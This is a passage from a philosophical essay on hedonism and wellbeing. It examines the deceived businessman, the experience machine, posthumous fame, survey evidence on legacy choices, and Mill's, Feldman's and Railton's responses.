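1. The respected man is better off than the deceived man.
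2. If hedonism is true, he is not better off.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

A hedonist can't reject the second step, so the argument's success depends on the first. Hawkins thinks comparing finished lives is better than asking people whether they would enter a machine. The comparison requires no choice, so reluctance to give up one's present life can't affect the answer. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, also prefers to compare lives that feel the same, and concludes that doing so gives us some reason, though not a decisive one, to reject hedonism.

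But the comparison runs into the freebie problem, since someone can prefer the respected man's life without giving up any happiness. Weijers, in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (2017), argues that the structure of the thought experiment makes it unreliable as evidence about wellbeing. One remedy is to make the deceived man slightly happier than the respected man, so that anyone who still thinks the deceived man is worse off isn't just breaking a tie between equally happy lives.

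If he is worse off, it could be because his life was not as he wanted it or because he didn't know the truth about it. Hawkins separates these reasons by varying whether someone gets what they want and whether they know it. The table applies this to a man who wants his colleagues' respect, assuming that he is happy whenever he thinks he has it.

| The man's situation | Hedonism | Desire theory | Only knowledge matters | Sumner |
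|---|---|---|---|---|
| They respect him, and he knows it | better | better | better | better |
| They respect him, but he thinks they despise him | worse | better | worse | worse |
| They despise him, and he knows it | worse | worse | better | worse |
| They despise him, but he thinks they respect him | better | worse | worse | worse |

Of the four theories, only hedonism ranks the deceived businessman among the better off. But his case doesn't help us choose among the other three, so it could refute hedonism without supporting desire theory in particular.

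### How a hedonist can explain our reaction

One explanation is that we can't help imagining the businessman finding out. In real life secrets often come out, so we have learned to regard hidden contempt as dangerous. But he died without finding out. If his life still seems worse than the respected man's when we keep that in mind, the explanation must also claim that this habit persists even when we know the danger has passed. That may be true, but it is hard to test.

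Alternatively, we may be reacting to the wrong done by the people who deceived the businessman, which is easy to confuse with harm. Someone who secretly reads your diary and puts it back has wronged you, even if you are no worse off. To test this explanation, suppose a mathematician spends forty years on a proof and dies believing it is correct, but it contains an error that nobody had noticed. If we judge that her life went less well for her than if the proof had been sound, anger at a wrongdoer can't explain our judgement, because nobody wronged her. That judgement seems less certain than the one about the businessman, which suggests that anger explains part of our reaction to his case.

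A hedonist might also say that the businessman's life was bad in some way other than being bad for him. Heathwood's distinction between a life that is good for someone and one that is moral, meaningful or excellent allows this. The businessman may have behaved perfectly well, so it is more plausible that his life lacked meaning or achievement than that it was immoral. But people also feel sorry for him and wish for his sake that his family had loved him, and the hedonist has to say that this sympathy is misplaced.

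Kagan suggested in 1994 that the businessman's life may have gone badly even though he himself was not badly off. His life included his marriage and his standing among his colleagues, so their contempt was part of it. But their contempt changed nothing in him, and Kagan holds, in a line Alwood quotes, that "individual well-being is a state of the individual person".

This would let a hedonist agree that something went wrong without giving up hedonism. But if people care about how their lives go as well as how well off they are, wellbeing in Kagan's narrow sense is only part of what they sensibly want for themselves. Kagan's principle also doesn't by itself imply the experience requirement, because a small tumour that never causes symptoms is a change in a person but needn't affect their experience. Alwood therefore adds that the change must be one the person could be aware of, but someone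 who doubts the experience requirement will probably doubt this too.

### Van Gogh's fame

If hidden contempt can harm the businessman while he is alive, perhaps a scandal can harm him after his death. A rival might use forged evidence to ruin a dead scientist's reputation, or a hospital might close a year after the death of the woman who devoted her life to founding it. Hedonists must say that neither the scientist nor the founder is worse off.

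Bramble argues for the experience requirement, which says that nothing can benefit or harm people without affecting their experience. If success or fame could benefit people without affecting their experience, it could do so after they were dead. But nothing can benefit or harm the dead. As evidence that the dead can't benefit, Bramble points to artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who were lonely, ill and in despair at how few people appreciated their work. Both became very famous after they died. If that had been good for them, their lives would not have been so unfortunate, yet we still think their lives were tragic.

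Posthumous fame might have been good for van Gogh without making up for decades of misery. Bramble replies that we would need a principled reason to think posthumous benefits are always small. A desire theorist can at least explain this case. Van Gogh presumably wanted health, company and recognition during his lifetime, and fame after his death gave him none of these. This explanation wouldn't cover an artist who cared only about posthumous fame and got it. A desire theorist who counts such desires would have to say that this artist's life went well, however miserable it was.

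Someone could also accept that the businessman's colleagues harmed him but deny that anything can harm the dead. Friendship, for example, requires two living people, so a false friend can deprive you of it only while you are alive. Bramble asks why being alive should matter if experience doesn't. That question is easy to answer for friendship but harder for reputation, which can outlast the person.

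Willem van der Deijl gives another argument for the requirement in *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare*. He starts from the claim that all and only sentient beings have wellbeing. If wellbeing can change without any change in experience, it is puzzling that a being needs experience to have wellbeing at all. But if enjoyment is part of every benefit, as in Alwood's version, then only beings that can feel will benefit from anything. The deceived businessman could still be worse off than the respected man, because he never had the love and respect he thought he was enjoying.

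Alwood finds these arguments plausible, but reports that Lin has argued against each of them and thinks we don't have enough reason to accept the requirement. At most, the arguments seem to show that experience has some essential role in wellbeing, which is less than hedonists need.

### Do most people agree?

Philosophers' reactions to the businessman may not be typical. Dan Haybron told people about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisited* (2009) reports that they said the man was happy but lacked wellbeing, so they don't seem to have treated happiness and wellbeing as the same.

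Later studies are more favorable to hedonism. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that people's use of every expression tested, including "happy", "doing well" and "good life", depended far more on the described person's state of mind than on external conditions. A hidden betrayal affected whether people said that someone was doing well but tended not to affect whether they called the person happy. Most people therefore seem to think that wellbeing depends a great deal on experience but, unlike hedonists, not entirely.

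People's judgements about the dead are harder to interpret. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, had students read short accounts of good and bad lives. Each account had one version that ended at death and another that added a reversal of fortune afterwards. The later events changed the students' ratings of both how good and how happy the lives were. But unless the dead are aware of later events, those events cannot change how happy someone was. The students may have let a sad ending influence all their judgements about a life, in which case their ratings of its goodness are weak evidence of posthumous harm.

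### Choosing a legacy

People do make sacrifices for things they will never experience. The closest measure of this is a choice in the 2012 survey by Benjamin and colleagues between posthumous fame and an extra $20,000 a year. The Cornell students were told they would enjoy the work equally either way. The Denver patients saw a different version, in which the alternative to painting was a job as a graphic designer, with more money and more time for friends and family. The table leaves out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

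| Chose | Expected to be happier with | Denver patients | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| legacy | legacy | 24% | 44% |
| income | income | 60% | 31% |
| income | legacy | 14% | 17% |
| legacy | income | 2% | 8% |

About half the students chose the legacy, but most of them also expected to be happier with it. That choice makes sense even if only experience matters, because painters in the scenario are told that fame will come and can enjoy looking forward to it. Only about 30 students and fewer than a dozen patients gave up happiness for something they would never experience (bottom row).

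The survey didn't include a version of the scenario in which the painter forgets the choice straight away and expects obscurity either way. That version could show whether people want the fame or the pleasure of expecting it, because someone who still picked the legacy would not be doing it for that pleasure.

Choices about betrayal raise the same difficulty. Suppose a woman would rather marry a faithful man than a more charming one whose affairs she would never discover. She may be giving up some happiness for the sake of loyalty. But she knows about the affairs while she is choosing, and the thought of them upsets her, so her choice may reflect how she feels about the prospect now.

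Even if we could rule that out, she might want a faithful husband without being better off for having one. Similarly, Hawkins says she would refuse to enter an experience machine because she would no longer know what happened to the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know even if knowing weren't good for her. Hawkins is not an experientialist, and she thinks such knowledge usually is good for her, but she doesn't think the strength of her desire for it shows that it is.

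The students' choices about income are another reason for caution. About twice as many gave up happiness for an extra $20,000 a year as gave it up for posthumous fame. If giving up happiness for fame showed that fame is good for us in itself, giving it up for income would show the same about money, which almost nobody believes.

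## Does wanting something for its own sake show that it is good for us?

Suppose a medical student ranks a famous hospital first, although she expects to be happier elsewhere. She hasn't misjudged either place, and she wants the prestige for herself. Her choice satisfies the first three premises of the argument from choice, but a hedonist can accept this and still say that the prestige did her no good. Critics of hedonism therefore need premise 4, the claim that what a person chooses in this way is good for them apart from any happiness it brings.

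This step is easy to overlook because "matters" has two meanings. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, finds the ambiguity in Nozick's experience machine argument. Nozick notes that we care about more than how our lives feel, infers that how a life feels isn't all that matters, and concludes that there is more to a good life than happiness. But if you say it matters to you whether it rains today, you only mean that you have hopes about the weather. If you say that philosophy is all that matters in life, you may mean that nothing else makes a life go well. Prestige clearly matters to the student in the first sense, but the hedonist denies that it matters in the second.

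### Is getting what you want a benefit in itself?

One could defend premise 4 by saying that benefit consists in getting what you want. On this view, the student wanted prestige and got it, so she is better off in that respect.

Inferring that something is good for us because we want it for its own sake assumes a desire theory of wellbeing, so it begs the question against hedonism. The surveys also add almost nothing to this argument, because we hardly need a survey to know that people want things besides pleasure. A desire theorist may have good independent reasons for the theory, but then those reasons would refute hedonism, rather than the surveys.

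The theory also has problems of its own. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people's preferences aren't always self-interested and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Premises 2 and 3 exclude those cases, but they may not exclude one of Silverstein's. In that case, tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes everyone want to smoke, for its own sake and more than anything else. Smoking gives people no pleasure, and they are unhappy because they neglect the rest of their lives. When a charity offers them a cure, they refuse it, because all they want is another cigarette. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for these people.

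A desire theorist could refuse to count a smoker's craving because a chemical caused it, but would then need to explain why the cause matters. The natural answer is that the craving makes people miserable and that there is nothing worthwhile about smoking. That sounds more like hedonism or an objective-list theory than a desire theory.

Nozick didn't rely on a desire theory either. In 1989 he wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. Someone who agrees can treat desires as evidence of what is good for people without claiming that desires make anything good.

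### Are people good judges of what benefits them?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks economists can treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them without deciding which theory of wellbeing is true. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch says this proposal rests on three assumptions: people have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of what is good for them, and are aiming at their own good. Suppose a woman knows her drink contains arsenic, understands that dying would be bad for her, and wants to look after herself. She will not drink it, and her choice is evidence that drinking it would be bad for her.

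Premises 2 and 3 roughly cover the assumptions about true beliefs and people's aims, but not the assumption about competence. The medical student may know exactly what the famous hospital offers and still be wrong to think that prestige is worth having.

We seem to need some idea of what is good for people before we can check whether they are competent judges of it. Hausman accepts this but thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment adds to wellbeing and illness reduces it. If people choose sensibly where platitudes apply, we can trust them in similar cases where no platitude applies. One of Hersch's examples is whether to make school uniforms from cotton or polyester. No platitude covers that choice, but people who choose comfortable shoes can probably choose comfortable shirts.

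It is obvious that illness is bad for people, but not that it would still be bad if it made no difference to how they felt. Hedonists can agree that people are usually good judges of what benefits them, since on their view this mainly requires knowing what one will enjoy. Being good at choosing shirts and holidays one will enjoy doesn't show that one can recognise goods that bring no enjoyment.

Hersch's main objection is that the platitudes support other measures of wellbeing just as well, including surveys of life satisfaction and records of people's feelings during the day. The choice of measure matters only when the measures disagree, and Hausman's account gives us no reason to follow people's choices in those cases. This is a serious problem for premise 4, because in every reversal the person chooses one option even though their predicted happiness is higher with the other.

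### Mill's argument from what people desire

A hedonist might respond that desires are no evidence of what is good for us. But the most famous argument for hedonism relies on them. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and similarly that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Everyone desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is good for that person. (Mill went on to argue that the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together, but a hedonist about wellbeing doesn't need that step.)

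Critics reply that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring. As Atkinson explains the charge, Mill deduces a value judgement from a purely factual statement. Sayre-McCord (2009) defends Mill in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, and the argument can be read more charitably. Mill wrote of evidence, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) points out that he didn't claim to offer a tidy deduction. We trust our eyes although they sometimes deceive us, and Mill may have thought we should trust our desires in the same way.

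On the more charitable reading, desiring happiness is evidence that happiness is good. This is awkward for hedonists, because desiring truth, status or a legacy for its own sake would then be evidence that these are good too. Mill recognised that "by the same rule" he had to show that people never desire anything except happiness, and he admitted that they seem to desire virtue as genuinely as pleasure.

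Mill's solution was that other things can become parts of a person's happiness. Money, for example, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. We first want it for what it can buy, then come to associate it with the pleasures it buys, and may end up wanting it for itself. Having money then makes a miser happy and losing it makes him unhappy, so Mill concluded that the miser's desire for money is part of his desire for happiness.

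Mill's account fits a miser who enjoys being rich, but not the medical student, who expects to be less happy at the famous hospital even after allowing for the pleasure of working there. If prestige still counts as part of her happiness, "happiness" no longer means pleasant experience, and Mill's conclusion is no longer hedonist.

Mill might say instead that the student is acting from habit. He accepted that people with fixed purposes sometimes pursue them even when the pain outweighs the pleasure, but he denied that habit gives us any reason to think what they pursue is good in itself. A student who has competed for places since she was eleven may well have such a habit. But on Mill's account, people acting from habit no longer desire the thing for itself, or desire it only because they are already pursuing it. If the student can say what attracts her about prestige and still finds it attractive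 when she stops to think, habit is a poor explanation of her choice.

### Why we want things other than pleasure

A better reply for hedonists is to accept that people want other things for their own sake, and to explain these desires without supposing that the things are good in themselves.

Silverstein draws on the work of Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who argue that pleasure shapes our desires. Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she gets good marks. She enjoys the praise, so she wants to do well, and eventually she wants to be top of the class even when nobody will praise her for it. Twenty years later she ranks the famous hospital first because she still wants to be the best, although being the best no longer makes her happy.

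According to Silverstein, we don't simply learn to want happiness because, given the paradox of hedonism, experience discourages people from aiming only at their own happiness. Friendship and independence tend to make people happy, so experience strengthens the desire for them. Our attachment to the truth would develop in the same way. Deception causes no suffering in the experience machine, but we developed our desires in a world without such machines.

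Bramble reports that Crisp suggests an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself probably became better hunters, whom others rewarded with food and esteem. They may have passed these attitudes on to us because the attitudes helped them survive and have children, whether or not achievement was good for anyone in itself.

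Explaining where a desire came from isn't enough to discredit it. You may have learned that seven eights are fifty-six because a teacher gave you sweets for the right answer, but it is still true. The hedonist has to show that we would want something even if it weren't good for us. This seems likely for prestige, since wanting to outdo others has obvious rewards. It is less clear for friendship or knowledge. An objective-list theorist can say that people tend to enjoy things that are good for them. If so, learning from pleasure will often lead people to want what is good in itself.

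Our desire for pleasure also has an evolutionary history. Animals that enjoyed eating and disliked injury left more descendants, so we would probably want pleasure whether or not it was good for us. If this kind of history discredits our desire for achievement, it discredits our desire for pleasure too, and Mill's argument fails along with the argument from choice.

Silverstein thinks the history of our desires supports hedonism, because if they all came from experiences of happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself. Lin rejects this inference by comparing it with one about evolution. Even if we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, it doesn't follow that we should trust our other value judgements less than the judgement that reproductive success is good. Similarly, even if happiness produced all our desires, the things we desire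 could be good for other reasons. Lin allows that the inference would work if being good for someone just meant playing this role in forming their desires, but finds that view implausible and notes that Silverstein doesn't hold it.

A hedonist can answer that we don't need to look at our desires to know that pain is bad. Someone who burns their hand can tell from how it feels, and learning about natural selection won't change their mind. This is a good reason to be more confident about pleasure and pain than about prestige. But it doesn't show that nothing else is good or bad for us.

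The learning explanation also predicts that repeated unpleasant experiences will weaken a desire. Silverstein says they would eventually destroy even a philosopher's desire to study philosophy. If pleasure taught the medical student to want prestige, she should start to lose interest after some miserable years at a prestigious hospital. If she still wants it as much as ever, something else must be sustaining the desire. The survey of medical students doesn't test this, because the students ranked the hospitals before working there.

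### How much should reversals change our minds?

People's choices can be evidence against hedonism without refuting it. The invented numbers below illustrate how strong that evidence might be and what its strength depends on.

Suppose you start out thinking that hedonism is as likely to be true as the view that there are non-hedonic goods. You then learn that people make reversals. If there are non-hedonic goods, we would expect people to give up some happiness for them, so let the probability of finding reversals be 0.9. If hedonism is true, people will still make mistakes and sacrifices for others, so let it be 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that there are non-hedonic goods is now

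(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

Now suppose you exclude error and altruism and still find reversals. These would be more surprising if hedonism were true, so we can lower their probability given hedonism from 0.6 to 0.2. If we leave their probability given that hedonism is false at 0.9, the probability that hedonism is false is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

How confident people end up being in hedonism depends on how confident they were at the start. Someone who was 90% sure of it would still be 67% sure afterwards.

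Silverstein could also object to the figure of 0.2. If pleasure teaches people to want status for its own sake, they will knowingly give up happiness for it even if hedonism is true. Excluding errors and altruism doesn't exclude these choices. If we therefore set the figure at 0.8, the evidence raises the probability of non-hedonic goods only from 50% to 53%. A desire theorist would in effect set the figure at zero, because if benefit consists in getting what we want, hedonism can't be true while people want other things for themselves. The probability of non-hedonic goods would then be 100%, but only because we had assumed a desire theory.

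Each reversal counts as a new piece of evidence only if it is independent of the others. Each independent reversal would multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so ten of them would take us from 50% to over 98%. But if growing up in a competitive culture explains why one student wants prestige, it probably explains why her classmates do too. We would learn more from someone who grew up thinking status was silly and changed their mind after living with and without it.

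### Asking which life is better

Critics of hedonism can also return to Lin's argument, which compares lives that feel the same. They can compare the mathematician who never learns that her proof contains a mistake with one whose life feels exactly the same but whose proof is correct. If the second is even slightly better off, hedonism is false.

This argument doesn't need premise 4, because it doesn't infer what is good for people from what they want. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone chose by mistake or for someone else's sake. The example of addictive cigarettes is no objection to it either. Silverstein's use of the example relies on the same kind of judgement as this argument, since he expects us to see that smoking does people no good and concludes from this that desires can mislead.

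A hedonist may say that Lin's argument begs the question, since nobody who accepts hedonism would agree that the second mathematician was better off. Lin replies that the premises of any valid argument can't all be true unless the conclusion is, so this alone doesn't make the argument question-begging. Under Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's test, which Lin uses, an argument begs the question if its audience would have no reason to believe the premise unless they already had a reason to believe the conclusion. The judgement about the mathematicians seems to pass, because someone who has never thought about hedonism can find it plausible.

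The argument assumes that we are judging wellbeing, and hedonists can question this, as they did with the deceived businessman. Silverstein points out that we may be reacting to a life's failure to develop what is central to human nature. Karl Marx thought that working and living with others were part of human nature. On that view, a life in an experience machine falls short however pleasant it is. James Griffin insisted that he would prefer reality because it would make his life better for him, but Silverstein doubts that we can separate judgments about wellbeing from these other reactions so confidently.

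The argument also assumes that our judgements about wellbeing are reliable, and hedonists can try to debunk those judgements too. Silverstein thinks they tend to reflect our desires, which come from past experiences of happiness. Bramble asks why wanting contact with reality for yourself would make you think it was good for people in general. He also finds it intuitive that life in the machine wouldn't be best for someone, though he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

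Hedonists can't dismiss all such judgements. Heathwood describes testing theories of wellbeing by our judgements about imagined cases, and says that virtually everyone finds it intuitive that pain is bad in itself. Without judgements like that one, little would be left of the case for hedonism. So hedonists need a particular reason to distrust the judgement about the mathematicians. Silverstein quotes R. M. Hare's warning that our intuitions suit ordinary cases and may fail in very unusual ones. That is a good reason to be careful about experience machines, but an undiscovered mistake in a proof is not very unusual.

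People's own judgements about their lives could provide similar evidence. The medical students' ladder answers come closest to doing so, because prestige had some weight in them but none in the students' predictions of happiness. But the students may have taken the "best possible life" to mean the most impressive life, or the one they most wanted. We would need to ask them whether prestige would make them better off even if they never enjoyed it.

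## Can a richer account of pleasure explain these choices?

Suppose the medical student says that prestige would make her better off, but only because she would enjoy it. The survey asked how happy she would feel on a typical day, and she may have answered with long shifts in mind. A hedonist could then argue that she is choosing a better kind of happiness, or a kind that the question missed, rather than giving happiness up. If so, her case doesn't support premise 1 of the argument from choice, that people sometimes choose what they expect to make them less happy.

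### Better kinds of pleasure

Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Crisp (1997) imagines a soul in heaven who must choose between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who was cheerful, popular and successful and died at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which feels only mild, drowsy pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's life contains 8 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 0.1, Haydn's total on Bentham's measure is 616, and the oyster overtakes him after 6,160 years. This is hard to accept because many people think that an oyster's life could never be better than Haydn's, however long it lasted.

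Mill agreed with them, and held that some pleasures are better in kind than others. His test is which of two pleasures all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. When they prefer one even though they know it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, Mill concludes that its quality matters so much that quantity hardly counts. If Haydn's pleasures pass this test against the oyster's, adding years to the oyster's life won't make it better than Haydn's.

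Mill's test comes close to describing a reversal. He wrote that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied with life. He denied that this preference sacrifices any happiness, because he thought happiness differs from contentment. Someone with greater capacities is harder to content than someone with few, because any available happiness will seem imperfect to them, but they may still be happier. So if a poet says she would be more contented as an accountant, Mill can reply that writing poetry still gives her the happier life.

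Critics have long argued that Mill faces a dilemma. If the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, a large enough amount of a lower pleasure should outweigh them, and Mill's view is no improvement on Bentham's. If they are better for another reason, such as being noble, then pleasantness isn't the only thing that makes a life good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

Crisp thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that only intensity and duration can affect how pleasant an experience is. Mill can say that the nature of the experience affects this too. A pleasure that lasts four minutes is better than the same pleasure lasting two, even though lasting four minutes isn't good in itself. Similarly, nobility could make an enjoyable experience better without being good on its own. If someone asks why noble pleasures are more valuable, Mill can answer that they just are,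 and Bentham would have to say the same about intense ones.

This reply keeps Mill's view consistent, but Crisp thinks it leaves a question unanswered. If nobility can make an enjoyable experience better, why can't a noble experience that nobody enjoys add anything to a life? Mill denied that it could, and Crisp concludes that Mill's view is too narrow.

It is also unclear where the higher pleasures begin. A series of pleasures could lead by small steps from the oyster's to Haydn's. If no amount of the oyster's pleasure can equal Haydn's, one of those small steps seems to make an infinite difference. Mill could say instead that Haydn's pleasures are only a thousand times better than their intensity alone would make them, but then the oyster's life would become better than Haydn's after 6.16 million years.

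The medical students fit Mill's account badly. They hadn't worked at either hospital, so they weren't yet competent judges. It also isn't clear that enjoying prestige is a higher pleasure. The sense that life is worthwhile is a better candidate, but it had less weight in the students' choices than in their predictions of happiness.

### Being pleased that something is so

Alternatively, Bentham may have been wrong about what pleasure is. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, argues that no single feeling is common to all pleasures. A massage, a joke and a daughter's graduation can all be pleasures without sharing a sensation. Hedonists who valued only a uniform sensation of pleasure would have to conclude that nothing good has ever happened.

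Feldman (2004), in *Pleasure and the good life*, therefore treats pleasure as an attitude. You have attitudinal pleasure when you are pleased, for its own sake, that something is so. A massage is pleasant because you are pleased to be having those sensations. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, sets out a simple version of the theory, in which each pleasure is worth its intensity, each displeasure counts as a negative amount, and the value of a life is the sum. To allow for pleasures that last for different lengths of time, we can multiply each intensity by its duration:

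value of a life = Σ (intensity × duration)

The attitudinal theory of pleasure helps hedonists account for people who don't care much about pleasant sensations. Heathwood describes someone who wants peace and quiet instead, and gets it. On a theory that counts only sensations, this person may not be very well off, but on the attitudinal theory their life can be full of pleasure, because they are pleased to have the quiet they wanted.

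It might help with the medical student too. Suppose the longer shifts at the famous hospital would make her experience 2 units worse in each of five years of training, but she would be pleased to degree 3 that she was training there. The famous hospital then comes out ahead by (3 − 2) × 5 = 5 units. If she thought only about her shifts when predicting her happiness on a typical day, her prediction would have left out her pleasure at training there.

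If many students were like her, prestige should have weighed heavily in their predictions of life satisfaction, since being satisfied with your life is a way of being pleased about it. But it weighed far less there than in their choices. So this kind of pleasure may explain part of the gap, but to explain the rest, the hedonist would need evidence that the question about satisfaction also missed a lot of it.

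The main objection to the theory is that enjoying something is different from being pleased about it. A reviewer of *Pleasure and the Good Life* borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone out riding is pleased to be getting the exercise but doesn't enjoy the ride. The theory seems to treat enjoyment and being pleased as the same attitude towards the same fact, so it can't easily explain how the rider has one without the other. Moods are another difficulty, because people can feel cheerful or low without being pleased or displeased about anything in particular, and a theory of wellbeing should count those feelings.

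If being pleased is enough for wellbeing, a student who dislikes nearly every hour at the famous hospital could still be doing well because she is so pleased to be there. Some people will accept this, but it is very different from the idea that made hedonism attractive, that pain and misery are bad because of how they feel.

### Counting true pleasures for more

Attitudinal pleasures are about something, so a hedonist can ask whether a person is pleased about something true. The deceived businessman was pleased that his family loved him, but they didn't. Suppose that for forty years he took pleasure of intensity 6 in their supposed love and pleasure of intensity 4 in food and music. Multiplying intensity by years gives a total of 240 + 160 = 400. A man whose life felt exactly the same but whose family did love him also scores 400, so on the plain theory the two men are equally well off.

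On a truth-adjusted theory, a pleasure is worth more if what the person is pleased about is true. If false pleasures count for a quarter of their usual value, the deceived man's pleasure in his family is worth 60 instead of 240. His total falls to 220, while the other man's stays at 400. The theory therefore implies, as most people believe, that the deceived man is worse off even though he never noticed anything wrong.

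A desert-adjusted theory counts a pleasure for more if its object deserves to be enjoyed. Enjoying a friend's success would then be worth more than equally intense enjoyment of a stranger's pain. The reviewer reports that Feldman is more sympathetic to this adjustment than to the one for truth, but that he adopts neither for judging how well a life goes. He suspects that people who object to base pleasures are projecting their own tastes, and that those who object to false pleasures are looking at a life from the outside instead of imagining living it.

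Philosophers disagree about whether the adjusted theories are still forms of hedonism. *Hedonism* compares them to an office where only the telephone makes noise. The amount of noise still depends on other things, such as how many people have the number. Similarly, pleasure could be the only source of wellbeing even if truth or desert affects how much each pleasure contributes.

The analogy shows that the adjusted theories are coherent, but the chapter gives a reason to doubt that they keep what attracted people to hedonism. Suppose you enjoy owning a Ferrari, and the value of your enjoyment depends on how worthwhile Ferraris are. You may not know how worthwhile they are, so you may not know how well your own life is going. Anyone drawn to hedonism by the experience requirement should find this hard to accept.

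Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, classes a theory as a hybrid if how much something adds to wellbeing depends partly on a further property it has. By that test, a theory that gives more weight to worthwhile pleasures is a hybrid of hedonism and an objective list. Fanciullo also develops a version of hedonism that does not adjust the weight of pleasures. It holds that our intuitions about what is good for people track the things that have reliably led us to enjoyment, which would explain why truth and friendship seem good in themselves.

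Eden Lin argues on the assumption that hedonists must rank two lives equally if the lives feel exactly the same. A truth-adjusted hedonist can reject that assumption, but must then agree with hedonism's critics that something a person never experiences can make their life go worse. That concession matters more than whether the adjusted theories are still called hedonism.

Even so, the adjusted theory doesn't make truth good on its own. Suppose a man takes pleasure of intensity 6 in an old friendship, but his Stasi file would show that the friend informed on him. Because his pleasure rests on a false belief, the theory counts it as only 1.5. If he reads the file, he loses that pleasure and gains a sorrow of intensity 3, so he is 4.5 units worse off for as long as the sorrow lasts. He might still read it because he wants to know what happened in his own life, but the theory can't count the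 knowledge as a benefit, because he takes no pleasure in it.

### Happiness as the measure of a life

Railton (1984) helps hedonists in a different way, by separating what makes a life go best from what people should think about as they live it. Whenever possible, a subjective hedonist tries to work out which action will make them happiest. Objective hedonism is only the view that people should do what would in fact make them happiest. A sophisticated hedonist wants the happiest life available but is ready to stop thinking about happiness whenever thinking about it gets in the way.

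Railton compares a sophisticated hedonist to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A coach tells him to concentrate on the play itself, and he learns to love it for its own sake and starts to play better. He hasn't deceived himself, because he still wants to win and would have given up the new approach if it had failed. In the same way, a sophisticated hedonist can love friends for their own sake while being prepared to reconsider if friendship made life miserable.

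This explains why a happy person might knowingly give up happiness on a particular occasion. Suppose a violinist practises every morning, even when she would be happier at the beach. Her commitment to the violin brings her 100 units of happiness over her life, and the dull mornings take away 30, leaving 70. If she played only when she felt like it, she would never become good enough to enjoy it as much, and would get 50. On any given morning, going to the beach might make her slightly happier overall, since one missed practice won't ruin her playing. But someone who went to the beach whenever it would make her happier overall wouldn't have the violinist's commitment, and would be less happy over her life.

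Now suppose she can choose between two whole lives. She would have 70 units of happiness as a professional violinist and 90 running a bar by the sea. She understands both lives and chooses the violin. Her commitment to the violin can't make up the difference later, because the totals already include any happiness it brings later. If she were a sophisticated hedonist, she would choose the bar.

Railton suggests that the happiest people may be those who would reject even sophisticated hedonism, and who might knowingly choose a less happy life because it realised other values more fully. He argues that this wouldn't refute objective hedonism as a standard, since a hedonist would then have a reason to stop believing in hedonism and become such a person in order to live a happier life.

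That is right about people who never have to make the choice, because their willingness to give up happiness doesn't make them less happy. But the violinist does make it, and ends up with 20 fewer units of happiness. Railton's distinction can explain how a happy person came to have values like hers, but it doesn't show that acting on them made her happier. The hedonist therefore still has to reject premise 4 and say that the extra achievement did her no good in itself.

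The usual objection to sophisticated hedonism is that it asks people to want things they believe have no value of their own. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, argues that rational people don't want something for its own sake if they believe it isn't worth wanting that way. Rational people who thought only pleasure was worth wanting for its own sake would then want nothing else for its own sake, and would miss the pleasures that depend on caring about other things. Dietz counts this against a theory, on the grounds that a theory should work for rational people who accept it.

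Hedonists can deny that a theory of what is good has to be useful to believe. Some can avoid the problem altogether, because Dietz argues against the view that only wellbeing is worth wanting and that wellbeing is only pleasure. A hedonist about wellbeing can rationally love the violin for its own sake if they think great music matters even when it benefits nobody.

Railton himself is not a hedonist. He thinks most people's refusal to enter the experience machine shows where hedonism goes wrong, and prefers a list of goods that includes knowledge, autonomy and beauty as well as happiness.

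### Three difficult cases

The table compares how these theories deal with the students' choice of prestigious hospitals, the refusal of the experience machine, and the deceived businessman.

| Theory | Choosing the prestigious hospital | Refusing the machine | The deceived businessman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's higher pleasures | Good for the student if prestige brings a better kind of pleasure | Bad for the person, if the machine supplies the same higher pleasures | As well off as the respected man |
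| Attitudinal hedonism, plain | Good for her if she is pleased enough to be there | Bad for the person | As well off as the respected man |
| Attitudinal hedonism, truth-adjusted | The same, as long as the hospital is as good as she thinks | Can be good for the person | Worse off |
| Railton's objective hedonism | Bad for her if it lowers her lifetime happiness, though her ambition may have paid off overall | Bad for the person, though valuing reality usually pays | As well off as the respected man |

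Mill's theory doesn't help with the machine because the machine could make someone feel that they were writing a great novel. Mill might say that really writing one is a higher pleasure, even if it feels no different. But then the quality of a pleasure would depend on something outside the person's experience, and his theory would have the same problem as the truth-adjusted one.

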